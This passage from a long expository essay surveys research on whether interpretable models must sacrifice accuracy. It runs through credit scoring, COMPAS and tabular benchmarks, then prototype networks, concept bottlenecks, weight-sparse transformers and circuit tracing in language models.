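The theorems do not guarantee that anyone will understand the model either. In the first two, Semenova and colleagues call a model "simpler" if it comes from a set with fewer models in it, so even an enormous neural network could count as simpler if it came from a set of only 500. To apply the theorems to interpretability, the lender has to choose a *G* whose models its staff or customers can follow. It can then use the theorems to estimate how well the best model in *G* might do.

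Switching to an equally accurate model can also change who gets a loan. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants could disagree about as many as 20%, if they are wrong about different people. The lender might replace its forest with a scorecard without losing accuracy, but Ana's result could change.

### The price of interpretability

So far, each model has been either interpretable or not. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, ask instead how accuracy changes as the limit on complexity becomes stricter. For each limit *ℓ*, they look for

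the lowest error of any model whose complexity is at most ℓ.

Plotting these errors against *ℓ* gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model improves on its error or complexity without being worse on the other. Suppose the lender has a 5-term scorecard with an error rate of 12%, an 8-term one with 11% and a 10-term one with 11.5%. The 10-term scorecard is not on the frontier, because the 8-term one is both shorter and more accurate. Choosing between the other two depends on whether three fewer terms are worth one more mistake per 100 applicants.

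Some steps towards a simpler model can lose much more accuracy than others. Bertsimas and colleagues predicted average test scores at Californian schools from ten features. A model that used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches had a mean squared error of 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model using all ten. Adding local income, the share of pupils learning English and spending per pupil reduced the error to 0.097, so including the other six features would have reduced it by only another 0.002.

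These are errors on the data used to fit the models, so they leave out estimation error. On such data, allowing more terms cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because training can give an unneeded term a weight of zero. The longer model might still do worse on new schools. A lender that wants to know how much accuracy it will lose on new loans should therefore draw the curve using loans held back from training.

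Bertsimas and colleagues also argue that length is an incomplete measure of complexity. They compare two trees that each classify 50 iris flowers with three splits and two mistakes. The first split separates the species fairly well in one tree but not in the other, which makes sense only when complete. They consider the first tree more interpretable because they think people read a model one step at a time and want each step to be reasonable. This is plausible, but they offer no experiments with readers to support it.

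To include this idea, they add up the errors *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on that the model has after each step, weighted by a number *γ* that the user chooses:

interpretability loss = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

A lower loss means a more interpretable model. A large *γ* favours models with few steps, while a small one favours models whose early steps are accurate. The choice of *γ* can reverse the ranking of two models. In one example, a linear model predicts a child's age from height and weight. The most accurate version has an error of 1.13 after the first step and 0.25 after the second. A second version, built by making each step in turn as accurate as possible, has errors of 0.42 and 0.39. With *γ* = 1, the losses are 1.38 and 0.81, so the less accurate version is more interpretable and the user has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. With *γ* = 10, the losses are 36.3 and 43.2, so the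 more accurate version is also the more interpretable one.

A lender that keeps its forest and explains it with a simpler model faces another trade-off. If the simpler model is a decision tree, a bigger tree can agree with the forest more often but is harder to read. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies small trees of this kind, and measures accuracy as agreement with the black box, not with the truth. Earlier methods that could guarantee no other tree was better on both accuracy and readability could not handle large problems. Joshi and colleagues first search quickly for promising trees, then use a logic solver to check that no other tree scores slightly higher on both. This weaker guarantee lets them produce results on problems where the earlier methods produced none, but a much better tree could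 still exist.

### Whose interpretable models?

All this theory takes *G*, or some measure of complexity, as given. Zhou and Danks object that *G* differs from person to person. Suppose the best model of any kind has an error rate of 10%, the best that a loan officer can follow has 10.5%, and the best that Ana can follow has 12%. Requiring an interpretable model then raises the error rate by half a percentage point if the loan officer must understand it, and by two points if Ana must. If the theory gives no way to choose between those figures, one might doubt that it measures the accuracy lost to interpretability at all.

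Dziugaite and colleagues can reply that their results hold for each observer separately. *G* may depend on the task and the audience, as long as it is chosen without looking at the training sample. The lender would first decide who has to understand the model and then work out how much accuracy is lost by requiring that. This reply seems right, and it resolves the apparent contradiction because the two answers address different questions. If both the officer and Ana must follow the same model, *G* contains only the models that both can follow, so the best model in it can't be more accurate than the best model for either of them alone.

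The reply works less well for Miller's definition of interpretability, which concerns single decisions and allows for degrees. Dziugaite and colleagues classify each model as either interpretable or not, and they acknowledge that they leave out judgements about individual predictions. Their rule about the training sample also excludes the common practice of training a model and inspecting it before deciding whether people can understand it, which they leave as an open problem.

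Bertsimas and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree that can differ between people. Each user chooses what counts as one step and how much weight to give the early steps, and so gets a separate frontier between interpretability and accuracy. But the mathematics cannot determine which settings match what a particular person understands, so somebody has to find that out. If someone chose *γ*, which sets the weight on early steps, to make a favoured model look good, the resulting figure for the accuracy lost would be precise but meaningless.

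Sometimes some people can see a whole model while others see only part of it. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider a lender that lets its staff read all of its model's rules but does not want applicants to copy them. The lender therefore gives each refused applicant one reason. Only the staff need to follow the whole model, so *G* can be larger than if applicants had to follow it too.

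To reveal less, the lender may add conditions to the reason it gives. If it refuses anyone with an income under 5,000, it may tell a 20-year-old applicant that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with an income under 5,000. Zhong and colleagues count this reason as completely faithful because the lender does refuse everyone who fits that description, and they would add a notice that there may be other reasons. But the applicant's age made no difference, so she might wait until she turns 21, apply again with the same income and be refused again.

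## Measured differences in accuracy on tables of data

In theory, an interpretable model can be less accurate than the best black box, equally accurate or, when data are scarce, more accurate. A lender can find out which to expect only from experiments. Researchers have run many on data like the lender's, with one row for each case and named columns, and the results depend a good deal on which interpretable models and which black boxes they compare.

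### Three rules against COMPAS

Much of the scepticism about the trade-off goes back to COMPAS, a secret score used in US courts. ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) checked 7,214 of these defendants and found that COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65.4% of them. A logistic regression they fitted using only age and number of previous convictions was correct for 66.8%, although COMPAS can use 137 facts about a defendant.

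An algorithm by Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues produced an even simpler model from the Florida records. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could apply them in her head and would notice if the court had miscounted her offences.

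This is a strong argument against using COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. COMPAS may not be the most accurate model one could train on these records, and its makers did not fit it to Broward County, whereas the researchers fitted their own models to it. Dressel and Farid made a fairer comparison by training a nonlinear support vector machine, a flexible black box, on seven facts about the same defendants. Its predictions were correct for 65.2% of them, so the extra flexibility did not improve accuracy.

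None of these models predicts very well. The version of the data in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) contains 6,172 people and six features, and 45.5% of the people reoffended. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is therefore right 54.5% of the time, only about 12 percentage points below the best of the models above. With so few features, and so much chance in who gets arrested, there may have been no further patterns for a complex model to learn.

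### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO, the company where Bruce Hoadley had built his scorecard, ran a competition with Google and several universities. Entrants received about 10,000 real applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 facts about each applicant. They had to train a black box to predict who would repay, and then explain it.

Rudin's team at Duke University entered a model that needed no separate explanation. It combined related facts, such as those about late payments, into small scores, then combined those into one score. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin (2019) wrote that the team's deep neural networks and classical statistical models had differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Random sampling of the data could explain a difference of that size.

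A difference of less than one percentage point means that an interpretable model would have made fewer than 100 extra mistakes per 10,000 applicants. Models for these data are right about a little over seven applicants in ten, so if the black box made 2,700 mistakes, the interpretable model would have made fewer than 2,800. A large bank might still care about 100 mistakes, but they would be hard to detect in a competition of this size. With 2,000 test applicants, an error rate of 27% typically varies by about one percentage point by chance.

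### Additive models and black boxes

Two well-known cases could be exceptions, but older comparisons covered more datasets. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of highly complex ones on the UCI collection, a standard library of datasets. Hand measured this power as the improvement over always guessing the most common class, so the 90% figure can make simple models sound more accurate than they are. If guessing is wrong in about 30% of cases and the best black box in about 10%, a simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong in about 12%. It makes about 1,200 mistakes per 10,000 cases, a fifth more than the black box's 1,000.

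Ulf Johansson and colleagues (2011) compared opaque and transparent methods on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but often only slightly.

Newer studies test better interpretable models, mainly generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these with seven common models on 20 datasets. Two of the common models, linear or logistic regression and single decision trees, are also interpretable. The other five were random forests, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost) and two kinds of neural network. Kruschel and colleagues searched extensively for good settings, using 68,500 model runs, which matters given Efron's warning about uneven tuning.

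They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tables of data. Their result contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a black box may still be the most accurate model on a particular lender's data.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their own additive model on the 300 datasets in the TALENT benchmark. The model has a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair of features. Without any tuning for individual datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting classes. Boosted trees and several specialised neural networks were among the leaders. These are good results for a model whose parts people can plot, but the ranks don't show whether the model in first place was ahead by a tenth of a percentage point or by five.

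Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested what happens when new cases differ from the training data. For example, a lender might train its model when it has hardly any customers in their thirties with middling incomes, then start lending to them. To imitate this, the researchers removed a region from each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the removed region. They chose regions that were especially hard to predict with two other methods. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

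On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's R² fell by less than that of LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees. Its average advantage was about 0.25, but two datasets, including one of laptop prices, account for more than 60% of it. Without them, the average is about 0.10. The researchers tested their own model against only one black box, so other groups need to repeat the comparison. If the result holds up, comparisons on ordinary test data make black boxes look slightly better than they will be in use, because populations such as a lender's applicants change.

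### Choosing among interpretable models

A comparison can exaggerate the loss of accuracy if its only interpretable models are weak ones, as Breiman's did by relying on CART trees. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. They tried up to 50 settings for each method on each dataset, and limited ordinary decision trees to six tests in a row so that people could still read them. They included no black boxes, so their study can't measure the gap between black boxes and interpretable models, but it shows how much that gap could depend on which interpretable model is chosen.

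On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the gap in accuracy depended heavily on which interpretable model was used. The best of these was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a boosted additive model that can include pairs of features, like the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was a close second. Plain linear models were among the worst. Someone who used linear regression to represent all interpretable models would therefore have found a much larger gap than someone who used an EBM.

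On the other 79 datasets, the task was to sort cases into two classes, as the lender does. The methods' results overlapped so much there that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking, except that the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes was behind. They also tried to use properties of the data, such as the number of rows or how well a single feature separates the classes, to predict which method would do best. This worked for tasks that involved predicting a number but failed for the two-class tasks. A lender therefore has to try several interpretable models on its own loans before it decides that none is accurate enough.

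Symbolic regression did well on small datasets but fell behind on large ones. More computing time did not help, and the formulas stayed short regardless of the number of rows. Billa and colleagues think that the method's bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. This fits the theory that restricting models reduces accuracy more as the amount of data grows.

Interpretable models can also take more computing time to train. A method called GOSDT, which searches for the best small decision tree as a whole, produced much smaller trees than the standard method and was almost as accurate, but it took about a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". The extra time would hardly matter to a lender that trains a model twice a year.

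### Predictors rebuilt from explanations

A lender can also keep its black box and give people explanations of it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how much of a black box's accuracy the explanations retain. They trained four black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine) on 13 real datasets. They tuned each model and repeated everything on 20 random divisions of the data.

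They reasoned that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, the explanation alone should be enough to make predictions. For SHAP, they plotted each training case's SHAP value for a feature against the value of that feature, and drew a curve through the averages. The lender's forest would have one curve for income and another for missed payments. Ana's score would be a starting level plus the height of the income curve at 40,000 and the height of the missed-payments curve at two. The researchers did not adjust the curves to improve the predictions, so any accuracy had to come from the explanation.

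They did the same with LIME and with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction if every case had the same value for a feature, such as an income of 40,000. Accumulated local effects (ALE) change each case's value only slightly, which avoids unrealistic combinations such as a very high income with a very low rent. Selbæk and Hammer then compared these rebuilt predictors with the black boxes and with two models trained directly on the data.

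| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of the four) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The black boxes' average AUC was 0.017 higher than the additive model's. Out of 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, a black box would therefore put about 170 more in the right order on average. The number of extra people a lender would wrongly refuse can't be calculated from this gap alone, because it also depends on the cut-off. In practice, a lender would use the best of the four black boxes, which would widen the gap, but it could also add pairs of features to the additive model, which might narrow it.

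The SHAP curves did almost as well as the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which curves for individual features cannot express. They argue that explaining a complex model by such curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model. The black box, however, still uses the interactions when it predicts.

A lender that keeps its forest and publishes SHAP curves therefore makes slightly better decisions than it would with an additive model, but the curves leave out some of the reasons for them. An additive model's curves would explain its decisions completely. Ana's SHAP values for the forest would add up to her score, but they would not show how much of it came from the combination of her income and payment record.

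LIME ranked last partly because its small models shrink their weights and so understate how much each feature matters. Without adjustment, the predictor rebuilt from LIME reproduced the black boxes' outputs with an average R² of 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer used a regression to rescale each curve, this rose to 0.76, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. LIME's explanations contained most of the information but at the wrong scale, which would mislead an applicant who took the numbers literally.

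Selbæk and Hammer also proved that partial dependence curves give the best additive summary of a model if its features are independent. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP was very slightly worse than these curves. On the real datasets, where features tend to rise and fall together, SHAP reproduced the black-box models clearly better. No explanation method is best for all data, so a lender would have to look at its own data before choosing one.

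### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes in these comparisons learned only from the table at hand. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a neural network already trained on a very large number of artificial tables. The lender gives it the past loans and Ana's application, and without further training it predicts whether she will repay.

These models may widen the gap. The technology research firm AIMultiple tested several of them against older methods. On tables with at most 1,000 rows and only numerical columns, the best foundation model, LimiX-2, had an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. When the tables also had columns of categories, such as a person's occupation, logistic regression's average fell to 0.775. On numerical tables with more than 10,000 rows, three foundation models averaged 0.996, compared with 0.970 for XGBoost.

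This is a company's own test, not peer-reviewed research, and logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models. An EBM would have been a better comparison. Still, the result for small tables is a problem for people who doubt the trade-off, because simple models should be most competitive there, where complex ones easily overfit. A foundation model may avoid overfitting because it has learned from other tables what real patterns usually look like.

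TabPFN's developers evaluated it on about 140 real datasets, and *OmniTabBench* (2026) extends this to 1,815. But *OmniTabBench* mainly compares boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models, so it can't settle how much less accurate a good additive model would be.

Foundation models are also harder to follow than a forest. A forest uses its training data to build its trees, but not to make predictions afterwards. TabPFN takes the past loans as input for every prediction, so Ana's refusal depends directly on thousands of other people's records. It also depends on the artificial tables used to train TabPFN, which the lender has never seen.

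A lender could also use a foundation model without letting it make decisions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using one to find which features interact, then including those combinations in an additive model that makes the predictions. Breiman similarly used his forest to pick a variable for his hepatitis regression. If this method works well, more accurate black boxes could lead to more accurate interpretable models, and the gap between them might not widen as much as the test results suggest.

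### Asking people which models they understand

Almost all these studies classify models as interpretable by their type or form. Kruschel and colleagues examined the models' visual output and, according to Dimitriadis and colleagues, used six criteria, including how few features a model uses and how smooth its curves are. Billa and colleagues point out that these criteria ranked decision trees low, which most people would find surprising. They counted only terms in linear models and nodes in trees, and did not try to compare different types of model.

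In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) measured explainability by testing people instead. Using two public policy problems, they asked participants to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they thought they understood the model. The black boxes were about as explainable as the supposedly interpretable models, and there was no direct trade-off with accuracy. Bell and colleagues suggest this is because interpretable models may be less self-explanatory than researchers assume, and because more information about a model can confuse people. The second reason would fit the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

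Lukas-Valentin Herm and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, had users rate the explainability of five common kinds of model on two datasets. The relationship between ratings and accuracy was much less gradual than the steady decline in the DARPA chart, and it depended on the data. In a second experiment, adding explanations to the complex models could raise their ratings, by an amount that depended on the type of explanation.

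The tasks set by Bell and colleagues are better evidence than ratings, which measure only what people think they understand. Even these tasks do not quite measure interpretability in Miller's sense, because someone could pass both in Ana's case without knowing that her income mattered too. But the two studies do undermine the usual way of presenting the trade-off, because a researcher who finds that a forest is two points more accurate than a tree has not measured how well people understand either model. If people understand both equally well, choosing the tree loses two points of accuracy without improving interpretability.

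### Why the results disagree

Tuning alone can reverse a ranking. The researchers who introduced IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, reported that it could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM was often better, and they attribute the difference to earlier tests that did not let the EBM use pairs of features. A comparison can easily underrate an interpretable model in this way, even if nobody cheats.

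The choice of black box matters in the same way. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) compared boosted trees, neural networks and random forests on simulated data, for which the researchers knew the true pattern. The average errors of the three ranged from 1.03 to 1.39 when the true pattern was a sum of smooth curves, and from 1.30 to 2.32 when it was a complicated function. A researcher who used only the weakest of the three would easily find an interpretable model that matched it. The simulations also suggest that results differ so much between datasets because an additive model loses no accuracy when the true pattern is additive.

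People can create by hand some of the features that a complex model would otherwise have to learn. Suppose the lender's records contain only the dates of each instalment and each payment. A neural network might learn to compare the dates, but a linear score could use them only after somebody had turned them into a count of missed payments. The age ranges in the pneumonia regression were features of this kind. Rudin's claim that simple models usually do as well is explicitly about data with meaningful features. A comparison on raw columns will tend to favour the black box, while one on carefully prepared columns may show no gap in accuracy without counting the hours experts spent preparing them.

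Small and noisy datasets tend to favour simple models, and many of the standard benchmark datasets are small. A test on 500 patients may find no gap in accuracy where a test on five million loans would find one. The result can also depend on the measure, even on the same data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* uses a dataset of 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that labels every payment legitimate is about 99.83% accurate, so even a perfect model would be only 0.17 percentage points more accurate.

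Finally, researchers differ in what they count as interpretable, and a looser standard makes the gap in accuracy smaller. Billa and colleagues count k-nearest neighbours, which predicts Ana's outcome from the past borrowers most like her and has no rule to read. The GA2M for pneumonia had terms for only 10 pairs of features, so a doctor could look through them in an afternoon. The additive model by Dimitriadis and colleagues uses every pair, so 40 features produce 780 surfaces as well as 40 curves. Some of their published plots also show sharp bends where there were no data. The model counts as interpretable because it is additive, but a loan officer who had to study all those surfaces would probably call it a black box.

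## Accuracy and interpretability in neural networks for images and language

Every column in a loan table has a meaning, so a loan officer faced with 780 surfaces would still know what each one was about. The individual numbers in a photograph don't have fixed meanings of this kind. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, a photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Moving the camera slightly changes most of them, although the picture still shows the same bird. If someone fitted an additive model to these numbers, a reader would learn nothing about birds from its curve for the amount of red in one pixel. The model would probably also classify birds badly, since no single pixel separates one species from another.

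A single word means more than a single pixel, but much of its meaning depends on the words around it. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and "bank" can refer to a lender or the side of a river.

The useful features of images and text are combinations of pixels or words, such as the stripes on a wing or the subject of a sentence. A network learns these features during training instead of receiving them in a table, and it represents them by intermediate numbers that have no names. Understanding a decision therefore mostly means understanding those numbers. Developers can restrict training so that the numbers have meanings people can check, which may lower accuracy. Or they can train the network as usual and look for meanings afterwards, which leaves accuracy unchanged but may not succeed.

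### Prototypes: this part looks like that one

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, took the first route with a network called ProtoPNet. Rudin is one of the authors. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers (128, 256 or 512 of them).
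2. ProtoPNet compares every patch with its prototypes, which are stored lists of the same length. It has ten for each of 200 species, so 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the most similar patch. If *d* is the distance between the two lists, the score is log[(*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + *ε*)], where *ε* is a small constant, so a short distance gives a high score.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

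In one example, a photograph scored 3.954 for the head of a clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, corresponding to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With those weights, the clay-colored sparrow match would add 3.95 points to that species' total and subtract 1.98 from the Brewer's sparrow's. The last step is therefore a linear score like the lender's, but it uses resemblances instead of income and missed payments.

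Each prototype is a list of 512 numbers, and a person can't tell from the numbers that it represents, say, a head. During training, the researchers replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real photograph of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. This replacement can change the network's predictions, and their theorem about its effect on accuracy assumes that each prototype moves only a short distance.

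Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was comparably accurate to the same kind of network without prototypes, on the birds and on a set of car photographs. They had to combine several ProtoPNets to match some of the best deep models, which would give a reader several sets of prototypes to look through. They also used bird photographs cropped to the bird with boxes supplied with the dataset, so people had already helped find the relevant pixels.

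ProtoPNet uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so they describe the model itself, whereas LIME's weights can describe a different one. But the network that produces the lists is still a black box. A birdwatcher can see that one head matched another without knowing whether the colour, the shape or a stripe was responsible. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a separate, post-hoc method for explaining the prototypes, although ProtoPNet was designed to need no post-hoc explanation. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, instead show several patches for each prototype and report comparable accuracy. If the patches have little in common except a shade of blue, the birdwatcher can infer that colour mattered, but she could be wrong about what the patches share.

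### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers name some of the intermediate numbers in advance. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that one part of the model predicts concepts from the image, such as whiskers and a tail, and a second part predicts the answer, such as "cat", from the concepts alone. The second part can be a simple linear score. A person can also correct a concept. For example, if the first part misses the whiskers in a dim photograph, she can mark them as present and have the second part recalculate the answer.

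The choice of concepts limits the model's accuracy. If the list contains whiskers and a tail but nothing that distinguishes a cat from a fox, more training will not help the model tell them apart. According to Li and Huai's *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), labelling the training pictures also takes extensive expert knowledge and labour. Language models can supply the labels instead, but not always reliably, so Li and Huai estimate each label's uncertainty and account for it during training.

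Some developers add a side channel, which passes the second part of the model extra information from the image alongside the concepts. This can recover accuracy, but only by letting the answer depend on unnamed information. For example, if a model classifies a mole from the concept "irregular border" and 50 unnamed numbers, a doctor who reads only the concept may see only a minor part of what caused the classification.

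Recent bottlenecks do well on some tasks without side channels. *AnyBottle* (2026) presents a method that learns from a black-box "teacher" and needs no concept labels from people. It matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on four of six image datasets, doing better on one of flowers, and came within two percentage points on the other two. It also used far fewer concepts than earlier methods of this kind, so people have less to read when they inspect a decision. On these tasks, interpretability came with almost no loss of accuracy compared with the teacher. But the teacher for one dataset, ISIC-7, was weak, and the gap might have been wider with a stronger black box.

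Matching a black box's accuracy does not show that a model's concepts do what their names suggest. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this with artificial data, including pictures of robots, for which the researchers know the true concepts. They corrected up to one, three or all of the uncertain concepts for each robot. These corrections made most models more accurate when the models used the true concepts. With automatically generated lists of concepts, corrections sometimes reduced accuracy, which suggests that the names poorly described what the models used.

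The researchers also left out a concept, the shape of the robots' feet, and tested the models on types of feet absent from the training pictures. One model's internal numbers contained the missing shape. A simple classifier trained on those numbers for the new robots could recover it with 99% accuracy, but one trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The rest of the model could not use the information in that form. In another model, the codes for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical for any concept it could not recognise, so a person correcting that concept would change almost nothing.

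Language is harder to fit into a fixed list of concepts. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), which credits concept bottlenecks to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, describes such lists as too limiting for tasks like predicting which questions a student will get right. It proposes using a written summary of what the student knows as the bottleneck. A teacher can read the summary and disagree with it, but if a language model then predicts the student's answers from the summary, the teacher still cannot follow how the model reaches its predictions.

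### Language models with most of their weights at zero

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which contain two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers process each position separately. Both kinds read from and write to a shared set of channels.

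Transformers are hard to interpret partly because one unit can respond to many unrelated things. This is probably due to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units and reusing each unit for several concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to discourage this by leaving each unit with only a few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights by absolute value in each layer's tables of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a unit with 2,000 possible connections would have about two left.

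Miller's definition gives no unit for the degree of interpretability, so Gao and colleagues measured it by the number of connections a network needs to do a simple task. They wrote 20 such tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with an average loss of no more than 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86%. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average value, so that it no longer responded to the input. They call the part that remains a circuit, and treat a circuit with fewer connections as more interpretable.

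On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code equally well. The researchers also removed the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact, and the model then did badly on the tasks. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, at least on these examples.

The circuit for quotation marks has 9 connections. An early layer contains one unit that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one. A programmer could follow this circuit about as easily as the lender's rule.

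A second circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. One unit detects opening brackets, an attention layer averages its value over all the text so far, and another attention layer checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that averaging would cause mistakes, since two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The model did fail to close long nested lists properly. The researchers could also make it add an unnecessary bracket by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

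This is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit. Someone who had only learned the model's usual behaviour, like the clerk who predicted the lender's decisions from experience, would not have expected these failures. But Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also knew which task each circuit performed. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 it uses. Those of the bracket circuit have about 1,500, and the researchers doubt that anyone could make much progress on tracing it without knowing the task beforehand.

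They also measured how much sparsity reduced capability, defined as how well the model predicts code in general. When they kept the total number of weights the same and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but predictions became worse. This is a real trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, of the kind people often assume exists for tabular data. However, spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a larger network improved both capability and interpretability, presumably because training had more choice about where to put the connections and each unit needed fewer.

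However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of comparable capability, both to train and to use. If a dense model takes a day to train, an equally capable sparse one would take between three months and almost three years on the same machines. A developer with a fixed budget who chose a sparse model would therefore have to accept a much less capable one. The researchers think that better methods could reduce the computing needed, but not enough for sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

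The method is also far from producing frontier models, the most capable available. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but say that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible. They add that even if computing were free, more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

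A sparse model might still help people understand a dense one. In an early experiment, the researchers trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

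*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. Weights at zero need no explanation, so people can explain a large fraction of a sparse model weight by weight. Combining these explanations is still difficult, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

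### Tracing one answer through an ordinary model

Researchers at Anthropic instead study models trained without such limits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their first example, the model correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

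The researchers first train a replacement model, which keeps Claude's attention layers but replaces the units in the other layers with up to 30 million new ones, called features. They train the features to reproduce the original layers' outputs, with a penalty for having many active at once, so only about 235 are active per token on average. Having so few active makes the features easier to name. The researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas".

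The replacement is much less accurate than the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller model with 18 layers, using texts for which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement predicted the same token only half the time. This is too inaccurate for it to stand in for the original, so the researchers adjust it separately for each text they study. They copy the original's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which supply what the features fail to reproduce. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude on that text, but partly because it contains pieces that nobody has explained. This resembles Rudin's argument that an explanation cannot match a black box completely without becoming one itself.

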